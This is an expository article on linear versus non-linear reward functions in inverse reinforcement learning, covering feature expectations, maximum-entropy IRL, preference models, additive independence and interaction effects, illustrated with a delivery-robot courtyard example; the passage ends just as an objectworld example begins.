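# Linear and non-linear reward functions over features of the environment

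## What is a linear reward, and why is it the usual assumption?

A reward function assigns a number to each situation an agent can be in, and the agent's task is to maximize the total over time. Designers usually build the function from features, which are measured properties of the situation such as a car's speed or its distance to the nearest pedestrian. A linear reward multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A non-linear reward cannot be written as a weighted sum of the given features. The distinction matters most in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from demonstrated behaviour, because the linear form has been a standard choice there since the first IRL algorithms in 2000.

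### States, policies and features

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, so later rewards count for less. The value of a policy is the total discounted reward it earns on average.

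Suppose a delivery robot must cross a courtyard from a door to a charging dock. The states are the squares of the courtyard, and the actions are moves to a neighbouring square. One route crosses two squares of lawn and reaches the dock on the third step, while the other stays on paving and reaches it on the fifth. Two features describe each square: "dock" is 1 on the dock and 0 elsewhere, and "lawn" is 1 on grass and 0 elsewhere. The owner gives 10 points for reaching the dock and subtracts 1 point for each lawn square crossed, so the reward is r(s) = 10·dock(s) − 1·lawn(s). The trip ends at the dock. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the two routes compare as follows.

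| Route | Discounted dock total | Discounted lawn total | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the lawn | 0.9³ = 0.729 | 0.9 + 0.9² = 1.71 | 7.29 − 1.71 = 5.58 |
| Along the paving | 0.9⁵ = 0.590 | 0 | 5.90 |

The paved route wins, narrowly. In general, with features φ₁, …, φₖ and weights w₁, …, wₖ, a linear reward has the form

r(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s) = Σ wᵢφᵢ(s) = w·φ(s).

If the reward also depends on the action, the features take the action as a second input and nothing else changes.

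A linear reward is linear in its features, but the features can be any function of the raw state. For example, a driver who likes to travel at 50 km/h has a preference that no linear function of speed v can express, since going faster is good up to a point and bad beyond it. A negative weight on the feature (v − 50)² expresses it, because the reward then peaks at 50 km/h. Closeness to a pedestrian can likewise be a feature that falls off exponentially with distance. However, a linear reward can only add the features' weighted contributions together, so in the courtyard, a step on the grass subtracts 1 point whether the lawn is dry or waterlogged.

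### Learning a reward from people

The weights are hard to specify by hand. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) gave the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. A reward function needs an exact weight for each of these, and Abbeel and Ng were not confident they could state the weights even though they could drive. They reported that, in practice, engineers adjust a reward by hand until the behaviour looks right. In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) gave a simpler example of a car merging onto a busy freeway. A designer might give +1 for actions that bring the car's speed closer to the traffic's and −1 for actions that do the opposite. This reward ignores the gaps to the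 cars in front and behind, so the designer has to add more terms and tune them too.

In IRL, the learner receives the dynamics of the environment and a set of trajectories (sequences of states and actions) from an expert, and looks for a reward function that explains the expert's behaviour. Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Suppose the owner of the delivery robot walks it along the paving, and the learner already knows that arrival is worth 10. The paved route is the best one whenever the lawn weight is below −0.81, so weights of −1, −3 and −300 all explain the demonstration equally well. A reward of zero everywhere also explains it, since every policy is then optimal. An IRL method therefore needs a further principle for choosing among the candidates, and IRL methods differ largely in which principle they use.

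A preference query gathers a different kind of evidence: it asks a person which of two states or trajectories is better. People answer such questions inconsistently, so the learner needs a model of their errors. The common one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Toussaint (2024), in *Inverse RL*, a set of lecture slides, writes for two trajectories A and B as

P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)),

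where R is the sum of rewards along a trajectory. Only the difference R(A) − R(B) affects the answer. Equal trajectories get a coin flip, and the choice becomes nearly certain as the gap widens. If the reward is linear, the gap equals w·(f(A) − f(B)), where f(A) adds up each feature along A, and fitting the weights becomes ordinary logistic regression on differences in feature totals.

In the courtyard, both trips end at the dock, so that feature cancels out. The lawn totals are 0 for the paved trip and 2 for the other, and an owner whose true lawn weight is −1 prefers the paved trip with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 88%. Conversely, a learner that sees 88% of the answers favour the paved trip can infer a weight of −1, whereas the demonstration had shown only that the weight was below −0.81. The extra precision comes entirely from the assumed pattern of mistakes. If the owner always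 chose the paved trip, the estimate would go towards minus infinity.

### Judging a learned reward

Comparing the learned weights with the true ones is a poor way to check a learned reward. Doubling every reward changes no optimal policy, so functions with very different numbers can be equivalent. Arora and Doshi also pointed out that two rewards that agree almost everywhere can produce quite different behaviour. Counting the states in which the learned policy picks the expert's action is no more reliable, because one wrong action in a crucial state can ruin the whole task while barely changing the count.

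To evaluate a learned reward, researchers take the policy that is optimal under it and score that policy with the true reward. The shortfall against the best available policy is called the expected value difference, or inverse learning error. If a learner sets the lawn weight at −0.5, the robot crosses the grass and loses 5.90 − 5.58 = 0.32 points. With a weight of −3, the robot stays on the paving and loses nothing, even though the weight is three times the true one. The measure requires a known true reward, so it can only be used in simulations and other experiments where the researcher specified that reward.

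An error in the reward weights can lose the robot nothing in one environment but lose it reward in another. Suppose the gardener closes part of the path, so that the paved route takes seven steps and is worth only 4.78. Under the owner's true reward, the robot should cut across the lawn, which is worth 5.58. With a lawn weight of −3, the robot calculates that the lawn route is worth only 2.16, so it takes the paved route and loses 0.80 of the true reward. A transfer test checks for such errors in an environment other than the one where the demonstrations were given.

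A major reason to learn a reward, rather than copy the expert's policy directly, is that a reward can transfer to new environments. Arora and Doshi, following the computer scientist Stuart Russell, argued that even a slight change in the environment's dynamics can make a copied policy unusable, while the reward still applies and the learner can use it to plan again. A reward that works well only in the environment where it was learned loses most of this advantage.

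### What the weighted sum buys

The main technical benefit takes three lines to derive. Write the value of a policy π as the expected discounted sum of rewards, and substitute the linear form:

V(π) = E[Σ γ^t r(s_t)]
= E[Σ γ^t w·φ(s_t)]
= w·E[Σ γ^t φ(s_t)] = w·μ(π).

The last line follows because w is the same at every step and in every state, so we can move it outside both the sum and the expectation. The remaining factor, μ(π), is the vector of feature expectations, which contains the expected discounted total of each feature when the agent follows π. The two middle columns of the courtyard table give these vectors. A policy's value therefore depends only on the k numbers in μ(π), which capture the effect of the policy and the environment, and the k weights in w, which represent the person's preferences.

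Abbeel and Ng used this separation to let a learner match an expert without finding out what the expert wants. Let μ_E stand for the expert's feature expectations, which the learner estimates by averaging over the demonstrations. For any policy π,

|V(π) − V(expert)| = |w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| = |w·(μ(π) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the dot product of two vectors never exceeds the product of their lengths. So if the weight vector w has length at most 1 and the learner's feature expectations are within ε of the expert's, the learner's value is also within ε of the expert's. This holds for every such w, so the learner can come this close to the expert's value without identifying the true w.

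The bound can be very loose. It allows a gap of about 17 points between the two courtyard routes, but the actual gap is 0.32 because the lawn route's earlier arrival nearly makes up for the trampled grass. The bound is looser because it must also hold for weightings in which these two differences add up instead of cancelling.

To find a policy that matches the expert's feature expectations, the algorithm starts a list with a random policy and repeats two steps. It first finds the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the widest margin. It then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights and adds it to the list. The search stops when the widest margin falls to ε. Each policy's feature expectations define a point in k-dimensional space, and the first step finds the plane that best separates the expert's point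 from the others, as a support vector machine does. At the end, the learner can blend the policies on the list by drawing one at random at the start of each run. This blends their feature expectations in proportion to how often each policy is drawn, so the learner can reach points between those on its list.

Abbeel and Ng proved that the search ends after a number of rounds on the order of k/((1−γ)²ε²) · log(k/((1−γ)ε)), and that

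m ≥ 2k/(ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ)

demonstrations are enough to succeed with probability 1 − δ. The number of features appears in both formulas and the number of states in neither. The second formula is pessimistic. For 64 features, a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible total and 95% confidence, it asks for about 100,000 demonstrations.

Their experiments needed far fewer demonstrations. One used a grid of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 blocks, with one feature for each block and a reward in only a few of them. Each move had a 30% chance of failing and sending the agent in a random direction. The learner came close to the expert's performance after a handful of demonstrations. A method that copied the expert's recorded actions, and moved at random in any square the expert had not visited, needed many times more. The test favoured the learner, since the true reward was a weighted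 sum of exactly the features it had. Still, it needed fewer demonstrations because it described the reward across more than 16,000 squares with only 64 weights.

The other experiment used a driving simulator. The car moved at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic, and 15 features recorded its lane (counting the verge on either side) and the distance to the closest car in that lane. One author drove for two minutes in each of five styles. In one style, the driver kept to the right lane and swerved onto the verge to avoid other cars. The learned policy spent 74% of its discounted time in the right lane and 26% on the right verge, against 71% and 29% in the demonstration, and had no collisions. Its reward weights included −0.106 for a collision, +0.093 for the right lane, +0.008 for the right verge and small negative values for the other lanes and the left verge. Fixed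 weights on the 15 features can therefore produce behaviour that depends on the traffic, because the planning step determines when swerving gives a higher total reward. In the style whose aim was to hit as many cars as possible, the collision weight was +0.234. The evidence is qualitative, because nobody had written down a true reward to score the policies against, and a person picked each final policy by inspection from the 30 rounds.

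Abbeel and Ng said explicitly that their method may never recover the expert's reward. Their guarantee covers performance only in the environment where the demonstrations took place. A learner that gives the lawn a weight of −3 can meet the guarantee in the original courtyard and then fail when the gardener closes the path. The guarantee also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the features. If it isn't, the possible loss in performance grows with the largest difference between the true reward and the weighted sum used to approximate it.

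Matching feature expectations also leaves a choice open, since many different mixtures of behaviour can produce the same totals. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, settled it with a principle from information theory: among all the probability distributions over trajectories that match the demonstrated feature totals, take the one with the highest entropy, which is the one that assumes least beyond the match itself. Where actions have certain outcomes, that distribution has the form

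P(ζ) = exp(w·f(ζ)) / Z,

where f(ζ) holds the feature totals along the trajectory ζ, and Z adds up exp(w·f) over all possible trajectories so that the probabilities sum to 1. Every trajectory has some chance of occurring, and a better one has an exponentially higher chance. This is the Bradley–Terry model with every possible trajectory on offer instead of two. When outcomes are random the formula becomes more complicated, and the transition probabilities enter it.

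The learner then picks the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. The average log-probability of the demonstrations is w·f̃ − log Z, where f̃ is the average demonstrated feature total. Differentiating the first term with respect to w leaves f̃. Differentiating log Z leaves Σ P(ζ)f(ζ), the feature totals that the current model expects. The gradient is therefore

f̃ − E[f(ζ)],

demonstrated feature counts minus expected feature counts. Each weight rises if the demonstrations contain more of its feature than the model predicts and falls if they contain less, and the adjustment ends when the two agree.

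In the courtyard example, suppose there are only two possible routes, and that nine of the ten demonstrated trips follow the paving while one crosses two squares of lawn. The demonstrated trips then average 0.2 lawn squares. A model that starts with a lawn weight w of 0 gives each route even odds and expects 1 lawn square, so the gradient is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 and the weight falls. It settles at about −1.1, where the model gives the lawn route a probability of one in ten. The log-probability has a single peak in w, so gradient steps can't get stuck at a lower one. This also follows from the reward being linear in w, and rewards that are non-linear in their parameters generally lack this property.

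The method keeps the performance guarantees of its predecessors. It also handles inconsistent experts, because it gives the occasional poor trip a low probability instead of treating it as a contradiction. Ziebart and colleagues developed it on noisy, imperfect records of real driving, and used it to model drivers' choice of route and to infer a destination from the first part of a trip. Their model of the road network had hundreds of thousands of states and about 20 road features.

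### The assumption from 2000 to 2026

Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, trace the problem of recovering an objective from behaviour to Kalman's work on inverse optimal control in 1964, and the name inverse reinforcement learning to Russell in 1998. Ng and Russell (2000) presented the first algorithms under that name in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. For a finite set of states, they used no features, and the reward was a table with one entry per state. They introduced the weighted sum of features for infinite state spaces, where such a table is impossible. Juneja (2020), in a summary of the paper, explains that searching over every function of a continuous state requires variational calculus, which is hard to turn into an algorithm, whereas searching over the weights of a fixed set of functions is a linear program,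 which standard software can solve. Ng and Russell also used the weighted sum when they had only sampled trajectories, which let them estimate the return of each feature separately by simulation and then solve for the weights.

So the assumption began as a computational convenience, and other justifications came later. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) lists papers from 2004, 2006, 2008 and 2009 that all express the reward as a weighted combination of hand-selected features. It gives two advantages of using features: a reward over features generalises better than a direct map from states to rewards, and it carries over to any new scenario that has the same features. A non-linear function of the same features would share both advantages. The case for the weighted sum in particular rests only on the algebra of the previous pages and the small number of unknowns.

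By 2018 the linear form was one of several common choices. Arora and Doshi listed it alongside probability distributions over reward functions and neural networks, though they also wrote their survey's basic definitions in terms of weights and feature counts. Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli observed that most IRL algorithms require someone to specify the space of reward functions in advance, and built one that does not. Their algorithm constructs its own basis functions from the condition that small changes to an optimal policy bring no improvement, then searches the space those functions span. Every reward in that space is a weighted sum of the basis functions, so the reward is still linear even though the designer no longer picks the features. Toussaint also uses the linear form in teaching material, introducing it with the words "To simplify this, let's assume".

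In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) study a leader who commits to a strategy and has to infer a follower's reward from the follower's responses, as a ranger might with a poacher. They assume linear rewards, which they call a "popular modeling assumption", for three reasons. The reward is interpretable because the features are known. The algorithm can calculate how much each interaction would reveal about the weights and choose the most informative one. Learning also has a faster statistical rate than with a table of separate rewards, because a single observation can provide information about many situations.

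The size of that gain follows from their main result. After K interactions, the leader's loss from acting on the learned reward is at most of order d/√K, ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features. Suppose each side has 20 possible actions. A reward table then has 400 entries, and it is the special case with one feature per entry, so d = 400. If 10 chosen features capture the follower's preferences, d = 10, and the leader gets the same guarantee with 1,600 times fewer interactions.

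Linearity also makes it easy to tell when the data cannot determine the weights. The follower in this model chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, as in the Bradley–Terry model, so the logarithm of the ratio between two of these probabilities is a linear function of the weights. Bergerault and colleagues, citing a 2025 paper by Liao and colleagues, note that the responses to one fixed leader strategy therefore give a system of linear equations, with one fewer equation than the follower has actions. Recovering ten weights from one strategy requires at least ten independent equations, so the follower must have at least eleven actions. If there are too few independent equations, observing more responses to the same strategy cannot recover the exact reward, and the leader has to vary its strategy to learn more.

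## When can preferences be written as a weighted sum?

In a weighted sum, each feature makes the same contribution whatever values the other features take. Real preferences can differ from a weighted sum in three ways: a feature can have a curved effect, another feature can change how much it matters, or another feature can change whether it helps or harms. Transforming the features one at a time can fix only the curved effect.

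### Curved effects, interactions and reversals

The preference for driving at 50 km/h is a curved function of speed v, but it is linear in the feature (v − 50)². A weighted sum can represent a curve of any shape if the designer gives each level of a feature its own score. Boutilier (2014) scores cars this way in lecture slides on additive utility. Colour, body style and power each have a table of scores from 0 to 1, with weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Red scores 1.0, two doors score 1.0 and 280 horsepower scores 0.7, so a red two-door car with that engine is worth 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.35 = 0.85. However, the amount each feature adds can't depend on the other features, so red adds the same 0.2 to a hatchback as to a sports car.

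Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Suppose the owner of the delivery robot subtracts 1 point for a step on dry grass and 4 for a step on waterlogged grass, and doesn't care whether the paving is wet. Walking on grass is always bad, but wet ground makes it worse. A sign reversal is an interaction strong enough to change the direction of an effect. For example, a driver might like going fast on an empty road but dislike speeding past a police car.

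Transforming single features can't remove an interaction between them. If f(x) is any function of one feature and g(y) is any function of another, changing x from x₁ to x₂ changes the sum f(x) + g(y) by f(x₂) − f(x₁), whatever the value of y. Any transformation of a yes/no feature only multiplies it by a constant and adds another constant.

### A two-by-two example

Suppose a driver's reward depends only on speed and on whether police are nearby.

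| | No police (y = 0) | Police nearby (y = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Slow (x = 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Fast (x = 1) | +1 | −1 |

If a weighted sum plus a constant, r = c + w₁x + w₂y, fitted this table, then

r(1,0) − r(0,0) = w₁ = 1, and
r(1,1) − r(0,1) = w₁ = −1,

which is impossible. The constant and the police weight cancel in both lines, so adjusting them doesn't help. No fixed weight even gets the directions right: a positive one favours speeding past the police, and a negative one favours crawling along an empty road.

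Subtracting the first line from the second gives the interaction contrast:

r(1,1) − r(1,0) − r(0,1) + r(0,0) = −1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −2.

The contrast r(1,1) − r(0,1) − r(1,0) + r(0,0) is the amount by which the effect of speed changes when police appear. For two yes/no features, a weighted sum plus a constant fits if and only if this contrast is zero. If such a sum fits, speed has the effect w₁ with or without police, so the contrast is zero. If the contrast is zero, we can set c = r(0,0), w₁ = r(1,0) − r(0,0) and w₂ = r(0,1) − r(0,0). These values match three of the four rewards by construction, and the zero contrast makes them match the fourth.

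The grass reward has a contrast of −4 + 1 = −3, which is larger in magnitude than the driver's, but grass never becomes desirable. So a large contrast does not by itself imply a reversal.

### Where an effect changes direction

A product term lets the effect of x vary with y:

r = w₁x + w₂y + w₁₂xy = (w₁ + w₁₂y)x + w₂y.

One more unit of x changes the reward by w₁ + w₁₂y. This is zero at

y* = −w₁/w₁₂

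and has opposite signs on either side of that point. With yes/no features, w₁₂ equals the interaction contrast. The driver's table therefore has w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0 and w₁₂ = −2, which puts the reversal at y* = 0.5. If y is the probability that police are nearby, speeding pays on average below 50% and costs above it. For the grass, w₁ = −1 and w₁₂ = −3, so y* = −1/3. Wetness runs from 0 to 1 and never reaches that value.

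A reversal therefore matters when y* lies within the range of y, which depends on the environment. For example, a bolder driver might have w₁ = 3 and w₁₂ = −2, where y is the number of police cars in sight. Speeding is then worth 3 with none, 1 with one and −1 with two. In a district that never has more than one police car, speeding is always worthwhile for this driver, so demonstrations from there show no reversal. The reversal appears when the driver moves to a district where two or more police cars can be in sight.

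The weight w₁ alone doesn't reliably show whether x is good, because it is the effect of x at y = 0, and the designer chooses what y = 0 means. If y instead counts police cars beyond the first, the bolder driver's w₁ drops from 3 to 1. The reversal point moves from 1.5 to 0.5 on the new scale, which is still 1.5 cars in total.

### Independence conditions from decision theory

Long before the first IRL algorithms, decision theorists worked out when the values of separate features can be added. They call features attributes, and they call a function a utility if its average ranks gambles in the order the person prefers. The conditions depend on whether the person is comparing gambles or outcomes that are sure to happen.

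| Condition | Exact requirement, for all values | Equivalent form of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| x is preferentially independent of y | (x₁, y₁) is at least as good as (x₂, y₁) exactly when (x₁, y₂) is at least as good as (x₂, y₂) | F(h(x), y), where F rises with h(x) at every y |
| x is utility independent of y | The same, with gambles over x in place of x₁ and x₂ | f(y) + g(y)h(x), where g is always positive |
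| x and y are additively independent | Two gambles are equally good whenever they give the same probabilities for x and the same probabilities for y | f(x) + g(y) |

The standard reference for preferential and utility independence is Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 book on decisions with multiple objectives. A sign reversal violates preferential independence, since the driver's preference between fast and slow reverses from one column of the table to the other. It also violates utility independence, because a certain outcome is a special case of a gamble. *Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 1995) expresses utility independence in a form where a factor g(y) multiplies the effect of x. This factor must be positive, so it can change the size of the effect but not its sign. For the grass, g is 1 on a dry day and 4 on a wet one. For the driver, g would have to be 1 without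 police and −1 with them.

Utility independence is the stricter of these two conditions when a feature has more than two levels. For example, a driver might value slow, medium and fast at 0, 1 and 3 on a dry road and at 0, 1 and 1.2 on a wet one. The driver prefers going faster on both roads, so preferential independence holds. But an even gamble between slow and fast averages 1.5 on the dry road, which is better than a guaranteed medium speed, and 0.6 on the wet road, which is worse. Utility independence fails because the driver's choice between the gamble and medium speed depends on the road.

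Fishburn gave the condition for a plain sum, additive independence, in *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* (1965). He pointed out that many procedures for rating people and products are valid only if utility is additive, though this assumption is often left unstated. His proof applies to any kind of attribute and does not assume that utility is continuous. Because f and g can have any shape, transforming single features is enough exactly when additive independence holds.

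The driver's preferences violate Fishburn's condition. An even gamble between "fast, no police" and "slow, police" gives a 50% chance of going fast and a 50% chance of meeting police. So does an even gamble between "fast, police" and "slow, no police", but the average reward is +0.5 for the first gamble and −0.5 for the second. For any two yes/no features, the difference in average reward between an even gamble on (1,1) and (0,0) and one on (1,0) and (0,1) is half the interaction contrast. An additive reward leaves a person indifferent to whether two features tend to occur together. Feature expectations also leave this out, so a policy that speeds only on empty roads can have the same totals for speed and police as one that speeds only past patrol cars.

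Additive value can also follow from how someone ranks riskless outcomes, without numerical ratings or gambles. *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (Debreu, 1960) gives conditions for this when preferences are continuous and the features vary continuously. If at least three features affect the ranking, and every group of them is preferentially independent of the rest, then some sum f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ) ranks all outcomes correctly.

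The standard theories of additive representation do not carry over easily to the yes/no features common in reward design. Gonzales notes that they assume "solvability", roughly that a person can always offset a change in one feature exactly by adjusting another. This rules out applications in which some features are discrete. He also gives an example in which independence holds but no additive representation exists, because only two features are solvable.

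### Rescaling the total

Debreu's theorem is about rankings, and applying an increasing function to a reward doesn't change how it ranks outcomes. A reward in which features interact may therefore become a plain sum after a transformation like taking the logarithm.

Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, warned psychologists about this possibility. He imagined a memory experiment in which people recall items after 5 or 20 seconds, under two conditions, and recall falls faster in one of them. An experimenter would normally conclude that the stored information loses quality faster in that condition, but the experiment measures only the probability of a correct answer, and the relation between probability and quality may be curved. Loftus drew four such relations that fit the same data. The interaction in quality persisted under two, vanished under one and reversed under the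 other.

*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) uses a 100 km car journey to show that an interaction can depend on the scale of measurement. Going from 40 to 50 km/h adds as much speed as going from 60 to 70, so there is no interaction in km/h. There is an interaction in travel time, because the slower driver saves 30 minutes and the faster driver saves about 14.

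Rescaling can remove the interaction between two yes/no features only if each feature always changes the reward in the same direction. Suppose each feature always raises the reward, so that r(0,0) is the lowest value and r(1,1) the highest. Replace the lowest value with 0, the two middle values with positive numbers a and b in the same order, and the highest with a + b. The ranking is unchanged, and the interaction contrast is now zero. If a feature always lowers the reward, the same argument works after swapping its 0 and 1.

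In the driver's case, however, no increasing transformation T can make the contrast zero. Because T is increasing, T(r(1,0)) stays above T(r(0,0)) and T(r(1,1)) stays below T(r(0,1)), so speed still raises the reward without police and lowers it with them. Loftus called this pattern a crossover interaction, and Wagenmakers and colleagues call it non-removable.

The grass reward is on the boundary between removable and non-removable interactions. Wet and dry paving are both worth 0, and every rescaling keeps them equal, so weather would need a weight of zero in any sum, even though it matters on the grass. If the owner disliked wet paving even slightly, some rescaling would remove the interaction. Wagenmakers and colleagues extended Loftus's classification to include these boundary cases.

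Features with three or more levels can interact in ways that no rescaling can remove, even when there is no reversal. Loftus gives this example, where the rows are the levels of one factor and the columns are the levels of the other.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| q | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| p | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

Every row rises from a to c and every column rises from p to r, so neither factor changes direction. Suppose some order-preserving rescaling turned each cell into a row score plus a column score, so that cell rb became r + b. Cell rb exceeds cell qc, so r + b > q + c. Cell qa exceeds cell pb, so q + a > p + b. Adding these inequalities and cancelling b and q gives r + a > p + c. But cell ra is 0.50 and cell pc is 0.55, so no such rescaling exists. Double cancellation is measurement theorists' name for the requirement that the first two inequalities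 imply the third.

Removable interactions are common in at least one large body of data. In *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, Costantino, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) studied interactions between genetic scores and sex across 32 traits in UK Biobank, a British health database. They found 188 significant interactions on the traits' usual scales. Taking logarithms made 23% of them non-significant, and 46% lost significance under some power transformation. The interaction for height disappeared on the log scale, as expected if a gene variant increases height by a percentage and so adds more centimetres in men. The interactions for testosterone largely persisted. Loss of significance does not prove that effects are additive, and these results are not direct evidence about human preferences, but they show that an interaction in the data can result from the choice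 of scale.

Another genetics paper, *The geometry of G × E*, shows how to rule out some rescalings. Its main theorem concerns convex transformations, which stretch differences more at the high end of the scale than at the low end. If the original scale has no interactions and equal variance in every group, such a transformation can create interactions only in one direction relative to the genes' own effects. So if an environment amplifies some genetic effects and dampens others, no single transformation of this kind accounts for all of them.

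### Why rescaling a reward has a cost

A psychologist who only wants to describe an ordering can use any scale that preserves it. The choice of scale matters for an agent that adds rewards over time and averages them over possible outcomes, because an increasing transformation of the rewards can change the results of both operations.

In an example from Bacchus and Grove, a person assigns utility 5 to being healthy and wealthy, 2 to being only healthy, 1 to being only wealthy and 0 to being neither. The interaction contrast is 5 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 2, so the utility is not a weighted sum of the two features, even though the person prefers having each feature whether or not they have the other. If h and w are 1 when the person has that feature and 0 otherwise, the utility is (1 + 2h)(1 + w) − 1. Adding 1 and taking logarithms to base 2 turns the product into a sum, with a weight of 1.58 for health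 and 1 for wealth. This keeps the ranking of the four outcomes but changes some choices between gambles on them.

| Choice | Original utility | After the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Even chance of both or neither | 2.50 | 1.29 |
| Healthy only, for certain | 2.00 | 1.58 |
| One year with both, one with neither | 5.00 | 2.58 |
| Two years healthy only | 4.00 | 3.17 |

The person would take the gamble and would prefer the uneven pair of years. An agent that maximizes the rescaled reward makes the opposite choice both times. Linearising a preference in this way therefore simplifies the reward function but changes the agent's behaviour.

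Only affine transformations that multiply by a positive number and add a constant preserve every choice among gambles. Neither operation can make a non-zero contrast zero. When rewards are collected step by step, adding a constant to each step's reward is sure to preserve choices only if every course of action lasts equally long. In the courtyard, subtracting 1 point for every step lowers the five-step paved route from 5.90 to 2.22 and the three-step lawn route from 5.58 to 3.14, so the robot now crosses the grass.

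### Letting groups of features interact

A designer who can't remove an interaction can give the interacting features a joint table and keep the sum for everything else. A driver's reward might be

r = f₁(speed, police) + f₂(speed, rain) + f₃(lane).

Bacchus and Grove call the condition behind this form generalised additive independence. It requires a person to be indifferent between two gambles whenever they give the same joint probabilities for the features in each group. The groups can overlap, as f₁ and f₂ do here, and if they don't, the condition reduces to Fishburn's. The driver's two gambles give different joint probabilities for speed and police, so the condition doesn't require the driver to be indifferent between them.

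Assuming that the reward is a sum of terms, each depending on one group of features, restricts the reward only if the groups are small, since a single group containing every feature allows any reward. With ten yes/no features, a table of rewards for every combination has 1,024 entries, while a weighted sum needs only ten weights and a constant. Adding a product term for each of the 45 pairs brings the total to 56 numbers.

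Bacchus and Grove also showed how to draw part of this structure as a graph. Two features share an edge if the person cares about the correlation between their values while all other features stay fixed. The reward is then a sum of terms, one for each maximal group of features that are all linked to one another. The graph can miss some structure that generalised additive independence captures. For example, a reward of the form f(x,y) + f(y,z) + f(x,z) produces a triangle, which is also the graph of a reward over x, y and z with no structure.

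Asking people for the tables is harder than asking for weights. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2012) points out that the tables can be defined in more than one way. In the driver's reward, we could add 5 points for going fast to every entry of f₁ and subtract them from f₂ without changing any total. A question about f₁ therefore has no definite answer unless it also fixes the other features. Braziunas (2012), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, observed that plain additive models were still the most widely used in practice, although generalised ones are more flexible.

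Braziunas proposed choosing decisions and questions by minimax regret. The learner keeps every utility function that agrees with the person's answers so far, and picks the option with the smallest worst-case loss across all of them. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) applies the idea to rewards, because people find exact rewards difficult and slow to specify. Suppose the courtyard owner's answers place the lawn weight between −3 and −0.5. If the weight is −0.5, the paved route loses 0.53 points to the lawn route, which is its worst case. If the weight is −3, the lawn route loses 3.74 points to the paved route. The robot therefore takes the paved route, and it doesn't need to ask more questions if a loss of 0.53 is tolerable.

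In *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2011) assumed plain additive independence to make preference questioning more efficient, and tested their methods on autonomic computing and assistive technology. This assumption excludes sign reversals between attributes treated as separate, so a designer who suspects a reversal has to group those attributes first.

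### Preferences without numbers

Conditional preference networks, or CP-nets, can represent a preference that reverses when another feature changes, without assigning numerical values. In *CP-nets* (2004), Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues describe a diner who prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, white wine with fish soup, and red wine with vegetable soup. An arrow runs from the soup node to the wine node, which holds one ranking of the wines for each soup. Each ranking applies when all other features are equal. The resulting order, from best to worst, is fish with white, fish with red, vegetable with red, vegetable with white.

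In this example, soup is preferentially independent of wine, since fish soup is better with either bottle. But the better wine depends on the soup, and this alone rules out a weighted sum, because the weight on white wine would have to be positive with one soup and negative with the other.

Some preference reversals depend on two other features at once. Boutilier and colleagues describe someone who wants a red shirt if their jacket and trousers match in colour, and a white shirt if they don't. Even a reward with a term for every pair of garments can't express this. Let j and p be 1 for a black jacket and black trousers and 0 for white ones. With pairwise terms, the reward with a white shirt minus the reward with a red one has the form a + bj + cp. This difference must be negative when the jacket and trousers match, so a < 0 and a + b + c < 0, which add up to 2a + b + c < 0. It must be positive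 when they don't match, so a + b > 0 and a + c > 0, which add up to 2a + b + c > 0. These results contradict each other, so the reward needs a term that depends on all three garments together.

According to *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009), some queries about a CP-net take linear time when its arrows form no loops, but others are NP-hard even then, which means that no known algorithm answers them quickly in every case. Finding the best outcome takes linear time, because the diner can pick the best soup and then the best wine for it. Deciding whether one arbitrary outcome beats another is NP-hard.

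Boutilier and colleagues limited their model to single decisions whose outcomes are certain. An agent that acts over many steps needs more than a ranking of single situations. A CP-net can record that a driver prefers to drive fast on an empty road and slowly near police, but not how many fast stretches would make up for one encounter with a patrol car.

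## What does a linear learner do when a feature's effect reverses?

A linear learner must give each feature a single weight, even when the feature helps in some settings and harms in others. The weight is a compromise between the two effects, and it depends on how often each setting appears in the data. The learned reward can therefore work well where the demonstrations took place and mislead the agent elsewhere.

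### The objectworld reward

Objectworld is a simulated grid of coloured objects for testing reward learning. Choi and Kim's *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* took it from Levine, Popović and Koltun's *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*. The agent can stay where it is or move one square, and each action has a 30% chance of failing and sending it in a random direction. Let x be 1 when the nearest object of colour 1 is less than 3 squares away, and let y be 1 when the nearest object of colour 2 is less than 2 squares away. Choi and Kim's reward is as follows.

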